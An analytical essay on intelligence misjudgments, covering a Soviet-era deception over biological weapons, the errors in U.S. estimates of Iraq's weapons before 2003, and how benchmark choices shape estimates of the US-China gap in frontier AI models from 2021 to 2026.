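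Mirror-imaging made this easy to believe. Zilinskas points to a 1970 article in an American army journal about weapons that might affect only particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet officers probably assumed the same of the American one. They were also hiding weapons work in civilian laboratories themselves, and suspected the Americans of doing the same.

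American officials had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about the deception early in 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake". Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

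The messages reached Moscow while Soviet officials were deciding whether to expand their program, so the deception may have influenced the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' summary says that it may have reinforced an existing belief and so given the program some impetus. Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the deception had not affected the decision. Neither the Central Committee papers available to him nor the Soviet officials and scientists he interviewed mentioned it.

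The lack of any mention of the deception in those papers is only weak evidence that it did not matter, because they date from 1986 to 1992, some fifteen years after the decision. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the deception mattered, and thinks there was a 20 percent chance that papers from so much later would mention it if it had. Finding no mention should lower the probability only from 50 to 44 percent. The interviews strengthen Leitenberg's case, but few people took part in the original decision, and the Biopreparat scientists he and Zilinskas met lacked the clearance to know how their superiors had reached it.

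Better evidence supports other causes for the expansion. The Soviet program was more than forty years old by 1971, and it began when the United States had none. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Brezhnev, wanted money for Soviet molecular biology, which was far behind the West. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons program, wanted to revive it. Brezhnev took little interest in military details and left them to the Ministry of Defense. The Soviet Union also faced tensions on its border with China, and several former weapons scientists thought China was the intended target.

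Russia's 1992 declaration fits this account. Meselson noted in the PBS interview that, according to the declaration, Soviet officials knew the United States was well ahead when it stopped its program in 1969. They could have wanted to catch up whether or not they thought the American program had continued, and they might even have seen an American withdrawal as a chance to gain an advantage.

Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American program had ended, but may not have passed this on. If so, many scientists and officers sincerely but mistakenly believed in a secret American program, and those who knew better found the belief a convenient argument. Soviet intelligence never found an American site where biological weapons work was going on between 1971 and 1992. The Soviet program continued anyway, which suggests that its leaders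 did not depend on the belief.

The deception may still have affected the debate within the Ministry of Defense. The officers who thought biological weapons useless had a strong argument, because the Americans had studied the weapons for decades and then given them up. Reports that the Americans had secretly kept them would have undercut that argument. Smirnov might have won anyway, but the deception by the FBI and the Army gave him a stronger case than the truth would have.

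## Iraq's weapons, from the 1991 surprise to the 2003 war

In the summer of 1991, United Nations inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear weapons program that American intelligence had mostly missed. In 2002 the American agencies made the opposite mistake, telling President George W. Bush and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. In fact Iraq had destroyed its stocks soon after the 1991 war and had not resumed making weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003, giving the supposed weapons as its main public reason.

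### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq seized Kuwait, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no formal, coordinated program. The Robb-Silberman Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out why the intelligence on Iraq had been wrong, describes this mistake in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report.

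After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, inspectors and defectors revealed that Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium, which means raising its proportion of uranium-235 until it will work in a bomb. By 1990 Iraq had built four experimental centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iraq hid equipment and papers, and admitted to its large enrichment program only after International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors confronted it with evidence in early summer 1991. The American agencies concluded that Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

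Before the 1991 war, they thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. In 1995 Iraq admitted to producing about 30,000 liters and to arming bombs and missile warheads with it.

Iraq made its fullest admissions after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected in August 1995. It then also conceded that it had made more VX, a potent nerve agent, than it had declared. Kamel told the UN inspectors who debriefed him that he had ordered his staff to destroy the weapons. This was true, but it made less impression than the proof that Iraq had been lying for four years.

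Two discoveries in 1998 added to the distrust. American tests detected traces of VX on fragments of an Iraqi missile warhead. Inspectors also found documents indicating that Iraq had used fewer chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s than previously thought, so more might be left. Both discoveries concerned events before 1991, but analysts took them as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

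The inspectors left in December 1998, after Saddam had stopped their work. The CIA then had no source of its own in Iraq reporting on these programs, and a senior policymaker told the commission that the agencies were "running on fumes". Even so, as late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not seem to have taken any major step toward rebuilding its nuclear program.

### The estimate of October 2002

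In September 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorize war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee notes in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* that the agencies had never written an NIE devoted to the subject. An NIE normally takes several months, but the agencies had three weeks for this one and settled their differences in a single long meeting.

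The US government later declassified the National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002). The table compares them with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion.

| Program | What the agencies judged, and how confidently | Main evidence | Dissents | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a bomb by 2007–2009 (moderate confidence) | Aluminum tubes | State Department: no compelling case. Energy Department: tubes probably not for the nuclear program | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
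| Biological | Iraq had weapons and a program mostly larger than before 1991 (high confidence) | A defector's reports of mobile laboratories | None | Stocks destroyed in 1991–92, no mobile laboratories |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tons of agent, and was making more | Trucks in satellite photographs | None | Stocks destroyed in 1991, apart from some old munitions |
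| Drones | "Probably intended" to spread germs | Earlier Iraqi drone projects | Air Force: mainly for reconnaissance | Reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some flew farther than the UN limit of 150 km (high confidence), and Iraq was hiding up to a few dozen Scuds | Flight tests, gaps in Iraqi records | None | Range correct, but no Scuds after 1991 |

The agencies were most accurate about the range of Iraq's missiles, which they could measure from outside the country. They were much less accurate about how Iraq intended to use equipment that also had an innocent purpose.

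### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy, and obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. The CIA concluded that the tubes were centrifuge rotors. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be casings for 81-millimeter artillery rockets.

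The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as the casing of a rocket that Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. The Energy Department published the details in August 2001. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which supplied the government's experts on conventional weapons, advised that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later told the commission that they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. The CIA took the center's opinion as support for its own. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

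The tubes could have worked in a centrifuge, but not well. Each machine would have had a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of a prototype that Iraq had built with German help before 1991. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly building a bomb had ever run so many. The CIA replied that Iraq would build the machine it could manage, even if it was not the best design. This was a fair answer to the objection about efficiency, but it didn't explain why the tubes had exactly the dimensions of a rocket casing.

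Some of the other arguments that the tubes were meant for centrifuges were weak. The agencies wrote that Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 for a tube showed how much it wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube with looser specifications. Iraq's tight specifications were more puzzling, since it had accepted cruder tubes for the same rocket. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the engineers feared their superiors and were under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets quickly, so they tightened the specifications in the hope that it would help.

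Readers told that "most agencies" thought Iraq was rebuilding its program could easily miss that those agencies disagreed about the evidence. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached that judgment without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same judgment from Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, and from reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave the African reports little weight. Anyone who accepted both sides' objections would have had very little evidence left. The State Department's intelligence bureau came close to this position, since it thought the tubes were for rockets and called the African reports "highly dubious".

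The main African report, about a sale of uranium by Niger, came from forged documents. One of them dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. In the meantime, Bush said in his State of the Union address that Iraq had been seeking uranium in Africa.

### Curveball

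In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany began to describe germ-weapons factories mounted on trailers. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball. German intelligence would not let them question him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 of his reports by September 2001 without trying to check whether he was reliable. Its officers told the commission that they were only a "conduit" for the reports.

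His story appealed to analysts because mobile factories would explain why inspectors had found none. In 1999 the agencies had judged that Iraq was probably still working on biological weapons. By October 2002 they were highly confident that it had them, and wrote that the mobile units could probably produce as much in three to six months as Iraq had produced in total before 1991.

Analysts attributed the claims about mobile factories to multiple sources. These were Curveball and three others, who had supplied one report each. One of the three later took back his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts used it again. Curveball's many reports added little because they all came from one source, just as Proctor's economists would have learned no more from ten photographs of the same bomber than from one.

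An American official who met Curveball in May 2000 noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but that he sometimes behaved like a fabricator. That autumn a German intelligence officer warned a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up.

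On 19 December the division's representative argued with one of the CIA's weapons analysts about whether to trust the source. The analyst won, largely because the source's reports were detailed and technically accurate. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the reports in a speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, and nobody had told him about the doubts. The division chief says he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, shortly before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember this and says he would never have let Powell use the reports if he had known.

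Once Americans could check Curveball's story in Iraq, they found evidence against it. He had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed his office had started the mobile program. He said he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. It thinks he lied to get permanent asylum.

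### Up to 500 tons of chemical agent

Early in 2002 the agencies thought Iraq had between 10 and 100 tons of chemical agent. In October they raised the estimate to at least 100 tons and possibly 500, "much of it added in the last year", while admitting they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

The increase came mostly from satellite photographs. Starting in March 2002, analysts saw a distinctive type of tanker truck at about 11 ammunition depots and other sites. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the analysts inferred that it was moving them again. They inferred from the number of shipments that the army already had chemical weapons in its supply system, and concluded from this that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

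Each inference depended on the one before, but the analysts did not account for how the uncertainty accumulated. If the first had an 80 percent chance of being right, and each of the other two had an 80 percent chance if the previous one was right, the chance that all three were right would have been only 51 percent, too low to justify high confidence. The first inference was in fact wrong. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the trucks had been there for ordinary maintenance and supply.

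Analysts may have seen more trucks only because satellites were photographing the sites more often. Satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, and in March 2002 it expanded to depots not regularly photographed before. If a truck visits a depot one day in ten, photographs taken on ten days will show it about once, and photographs taken on 20 days will show it about twice, even though nothing at the depot has changed. Many of the chemical analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown.

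The upper figure of 500 tons reflected how much Iraq had possessed before 1991 and how much it could deliver. Like the 1957 figure of 500 Soviet missiles, it measured what the rival could use more than what it had. Two analysts at the Army's ground intelligence center still favored 10 to 100 tons and later complained that their view had been suppressed. The commission found that the center had passed up several chances to add a dissent.

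### A map of the United States

The agencies inferred the purpose of Iraq's small drones mainly from its earlier projects, at least one of which had been meant to spread germs. They also had a report that an Iraqi purchasing agent had tried to buy mapping software covering the 50 American states. They wrote that the attempt "strongly" suggested an interest in attacking the United States.

The agent said that he had ordered the software by accident along with some autopilots. A CIA analyst thought he was lying until finding an old version of the seller's website, which offered the software as the agent had described. Several analysts wanted to tone down the wording, but George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, heard their concerns only after the agencies' heads had finished their review, and he did not change it. On 7 October Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq was exploring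 ways to use drones against the United States. The agencies had largely backed away from the claim by early March.

### How concealment became evidence

Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied about its programs and obstructed inspectors, so it was reasonable in 2002 to suspect that it was still hiding something. The commission faults analysts for treating almost anything they learned afterwards as confirmation of this suspicion, but not for starting with it. When Iraq said the aluminum tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly took, and analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites.

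The error is clearest in a CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker, which stated that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile laboratories were "well hidden". The formula in the first section implies that the failed searches should have left the analysts no more confident than before that the laboratories existed.

Analysts also judged sources by whether they supported the existing view. One defector claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. The analysts knew this was absurd, but they still used his reports on nerve gas. Another source described a castor oil factory that could make sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so the analysts supposed that the factory could make both. Several sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, and intelligence officers tended to dismiss their claims as disinformation.

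An analyst has to judge a doubtful report partly by how well it fits what else he knows. But if he believes Curveball because he already thinks Iraq is probably making germ weapons, he can't count Curveball's story as strong new evidence that it is. The mistake also affected judgments about Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior chemical analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little left, until Curveball's reports convinced them that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

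The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had the weapons stocks destroyed because he wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, but that he stayed vague about it because he was afraid of looking weak, above all to Iran. Only a handful of his advisers knew. When he told his generals in late 2002 that Iraq had none of these weapons, they were surprised, and some still expected him to produce chemical weapons if the Americans invaded. This policy was strange enough that even better analysts might not have guessed it, but in twelve years the intelligence agencies did not write a single paper asking whether he might have given up the weapons.

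### The inspectors return

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could soon test some of the American claims on the ground. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. He also reported that month that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, no sign of nuclear work in the suspect buildings, and no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons reported no evidence that Iraq had restarted those programs, but found that one of its missiles exceeded the permitted range.

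Kerr writes that the inspectors had debunked the main nuclear judgments "well before the invasion". This slightly overstates how early they did so, since ElBaradei's report came less than two weeks before it. Still, the nuclear findings deserved more weight than they received, because a program to enrich uranium with thousands of centrifuges is hard to hide from inspectors who can enter buildings. If an analyst was 70 percent sure of a nuclear program and thought the inspectors had an 80 percent chance of finding signs of it, his confidence should have fallen to about 32 percent when they found none. The inspectors were much less likely to find the suspected mobile laboratories, which would have been a few trailers. If he was 90 percent sure of those and gave the inspectors a 20 percent chance of finding them, he should still have been 88 percent sure after they found none.

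The agencies had discounted the inspections in advance, judging that Iraq had let the inspectors in partly because it was confident it could hide its weapons. Iraq's behavior made this easier to believe. It had kept no proper record of what it destroyed in 1991, so it could not show what had happened to its old stocks, and it did not cooperate fully even when it had nothing to hide.

American policy required Iraq to prove it had disarmed, a defensible demand for diplomats to make of a government that had lied for years. But intelligence analysts adopted the same standard, which was a poor way to estimate what weapons Iraq had, because a country that can't account for old weapons may just have kept bad records. By this time the administration was also close to war, so evidence that would take months to gather was much less useful to it.

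### Bad analysis or political pressure?

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the main judgments in the estimate either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. According to CNN (2004), the committee blamed "a collective presumption" that Iraq had active programs and "group-think" that led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments. Kerr reports that three of its Democrats disagreed, because officials had made alarming public statements before the estimate existed and had repeatedly sent analysts back to revise their work.

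The Robb-Silberman Commission also found no political distortion of the analysis. Every analyst it interviewed about this denied having changed a judgment under pressure. But its founding order did not authorize it to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, so it could clear them only of distorting the analysis. The Senate committee later examined how they had used it, and in June 2008 its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had made significant claims "that were not supported by the intelligence", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

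Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, argues that the pressure did affect the analysis. Vice President Dick Cheney questioned his CIA briefers aggressively and visited the agency's headquarters almost a dozen times. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, said that successful political pressure is nearly always subtle and that few analysts would admit to giving in to it. Prados also found that the CIA had drafted a public paper on Iraq's weapons by July 2002, before Congress asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarized.

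The final version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), dropped the words "We judge" from its opening sentence and stated the conclusion as a fact. According to Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD*, the public read that Iraq probably had "a few hundred metric tons" of chemical agent. Only readers of the secret version learned how little the agencies knew about the stockpile.

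Pressure can't explain the whole error. The agencies began to raise their estimate of the biological program in 2000, before Bush took office, based on what Curveball told them. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had weapons, though partly because they shared reports with the Americans. Prados goes too far in linking Curveball to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. The CIA looked for a connection after the war and did not find one.

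Pressure is a more plausible explanation for what happened in 2002, when the agencies went from writing that Iraq could have biological weapons to writing that it did, and raised their chemical weapons estimate several times over. The commission's interviews support this explanation better than its verdict does. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure, but said the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Other analysts said they had leaned toward a worst-case estimate, with American troops about to face whatever Iraq had, but they did not tell their readers this at the time.

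Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, was less critical of the main conclusion. In his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that active weapons programs were the most plausible explanation for Iraq's behavior, and that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without necessarily making them right. His argument seems correct for chemical and biological weapons, but it is too forgiving about the nuclear program, because the agencies could have identified the tubes from documents they already had.

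### Would a better estimate have prevented the war?

A more accurate estimate would probably not have prevented the war by itself. Cheney had publicly claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the agencies wrote the estimate, and Congress, not the White House, had asked for it. The White House had asked for the public paper in May 2002, which suggests that it was already looking for a way to present its case. By March 2003, inspectors in Iraq had contradicted the main nuclear claims, which was better evidence than a revised estimate would have provided, but the White House still went to war.

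Congress might have been easier to persuade. Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee and an ally of the administration, conceded that it might not have authorized force if it had been given correct information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. But no estimate could have supplied correct information in 2002. A careful one would have told Congress that Iraq might well have kept some chemical weapons, that the case for a nuclear program was weak, and that the claim about mobile laboratories depended on a man no American analyst had been able to question. The House approved the war by 296 votes to 133, so at least 82 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. A year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many of them might have decided that even a modest chance of such weapons was too great a risk.

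A careful estimate would still have made it harder to win support for the war, since the nuclear program and the mobile laboratories were the most frightening parts of the case for it. It might also have given the inspectors more time. About 4,500 American troops died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011. The Iraq Body Count project has documented more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths in the same period, and Congress spent roughly $800 billion on the war.

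### What changed afterwards

The CIA was slow to admit its mistakes. Two of its weapons analysts pushed for new assessments in late 2003, one arguing that Curveball was a fabricator. Both said their managers then made them leave their unit. By March 2005 the agency had still not published a reassessment of the tubes.

Other reforms came sooner. The agencies that collect intelligence now had to verify their sources before an NIE could use them, and the CIA began to describe its sources to analysts in more detail. In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence and required the agencies to test their conclusions against alternatives. The commission wanted them to set up teams that were allowed to be "troublesome". It faulted Team B for arguing only that a threat was worse than it looked, and said the new teams should not do the same.

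The new Director issued standards in 2007 that told analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. A 2015 revision also fixed the meanings of probability words, so that "likely" now means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. About fifty years earlier, Sherman Kent had given up trying to get his colleagues to agree on a similar scheme.

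## Estimates of Chinese AI progress, 2021 to 2026

American estimates of China's AI progress have swung widely, even though Chinese companies publish many of their best models and anyone with enough computing power can test them. Outsiders had no such access to the weapons Iraq was supposed to have in 2002. In 2021 some officials thought the United States had already lost to China in AI, and in 2024 others thought it was two or three years ahead. In late 2026, estimates of the American lead ranged from about two to nine months.

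Most of these estimates concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The capability gap is the difference between the two countries' best models, measured in months or in scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training) so that others can download and run the models.

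### From alarm to confidence, 2021 to 2024

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission pointed to China's resources, talent and ambition, including a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It was describing what might happen if trends at the time continued, and later events have not yet proved the forecast right or wrong.

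Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's chief software officer, went much further that October, telling the *Financial Times* that the contest with China was already over. Wu Dao 2.0, a model announced by a Beijing institute in June 2021, seemed to offer some evidence for this pessimism. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. But a parameter count measures a model's size and is a poor guide to its abilities, just as floor space was a poor guide to the output of the Moscow bomber factory.

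OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and no Chinese company had anything as good. According to the research group Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release. People who thought in 2021 that China was level with the United States or ahead had therefore overestimated it. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that Chinese language models were well behind American ones and that fear of China was a poor reason to leave AI unregulated.

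Some observers then made the opposite mistake. In May 2024 Schmidt said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead. By Epoch AI's measure, the gap peaked that month at 14 months and then shrank. In November Schmidt said that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also puts the gap before DeepSeek's breakthrough at two to three years, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The German broadcaster DW says China was once up to five years behind. These figures may partly reflect differences that benchmarks miss, such as how reliable a model is in daily use, but they are too far above 14 months for that to be the whole explanation.

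Also in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task. One of its members told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. That was a claim about intention, and the commission offered little evidence that the Chinese government had decided to race. At least one Chinese company, a small laboratory called DeepSeek, openly said it wanted to build AGI.

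### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason step by step before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier and the full version in December. On 27 January the American chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a one-day record, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call.

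The low reported cost alarmed investors as much as R1's performance did. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this figure for the cost of the whole project, although it excluded DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. R1 was still efficient. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained it with about a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4.

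R1 showed that China was not years behind, but it was weaker evidence that China was about to draw level. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote the month R1 appeared that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, a policy group that Schmidt founded to carry on his commission's work, gives approximate readings from Epoch AI's index of model capability. On that index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three when R1 appeared. A forecaster who drew a straight line through those two figures would have expected China to catch up by the end of March 2025, but the gap grew to about nine points by November.

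Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge R1 even more harshly in retrospect, saying that nobody used it for economically valuable work. This is probably an exaggeration, but a model can match a competitor's test scores without replacing its product.

### How Epoch AI measures the gap

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and measures the time back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. This gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025, so the historical average does not measure the gap a year later.

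The result can be sensitive to small differences in score. In mid-December 2025 the best Chinese model in the comparison was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, scored 146.8. Because o3 led by more than a point, the gap is counted from its release and comes to eight months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as tied with o3. The gap would then have been counted from July, when the American company xAI released the stronger Grok 4, and would have been five months. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for Qwen3-Max, about 140 to 153, is much wider than half a point.

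In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so this is also a rough guide to the national gap. But the two comparisons are different, so the drop from seven months to four doesn't show that China had gained three months.

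### How CAISI measures it

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It treats each model as a student with some level of ability, *θ*, and each task as a question with some level of difficulty, *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

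1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the successes and failures together. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the American model that DeepSeek V4 most resembled, which was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

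The size of the gap CAISI found depends on how it weighted the benchmarks. CAISI gave each field the same weight, so the single benchmark for abstract reasoning counted as much as the three for mathematics together. DeepSeek V4 did poorly in abstract reasoning and very well in mathematics. Equal weights are reasonable, but someone who cared mainly about mathematics could defend a much smaller gap with the same data.

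The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. The suspicion has some basis. NIST, which houses CAISI, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Unlike the Air Force in the 1950s, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it published its scores. Other people can download DeepSeek V4 and repeat the public tests, but not the ones that CAISI keeps private. Keeping tests private stops developers from training on the answers, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's results on those tests.

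### The Chinese releases of 2026

DeepSeek V4 set a pattern that recurred through the summer. A Chinese company would announce a model that nearly equaled the best American models on the benchmarks in the company's own report, and government testers would then place it several months behind them.

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which implies a gap of six months. Its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a gap of four months. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in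 another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, while Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named, scored 60 percent.

CAISI's figures give little support to the conclusion that China gained two months on the United States between April and June. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI gives both scores. The exception was a set of cybersecurity puzzles, on which GLM-5.2 led by seven points. CAISI had also changed its test suite, adding a harder cybersecurity benchmark and leaving out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had been weak.

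Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) compared it with American models on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. By this count, Kimi K3 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Fable 5, the two best American models.

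The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later. In one test, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and it did clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had reached step 11. The testers did not estimate the gap in months.

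American developers choose flattering benchmarks too. In March 2026 the research program SPAR compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

The Chinese models can still be important despite a gap of several months. Cloutier and colleagues think that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, can do much of the coding work that brought Anthropic most of its revenue. A business that wants competent coding at a low price may not care which model is best.

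### Two months or eight

DeepSeek V4 shows how much estimates of Chinese AI progress depend on the benchmark. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like a model that was eight months old. Different tests can produce this gap without anyone cheating.

| CAISI benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Shortfall |
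|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics benchmarks, average | 98% | 96% | 2% |
| Cybersecurity, PortBench and abstract reasoning, average | 76% | 41% | 46% |
| All nine benchmarks, average | 87% | 72% | 17% |

The mathematics scores are close because the tests have become too easy. When two models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can't show how far apart they are on harder ones. As models improve, the gap on any fixed test will therefore tend to shrink toward zero, whether or not the weaker country is catching up.

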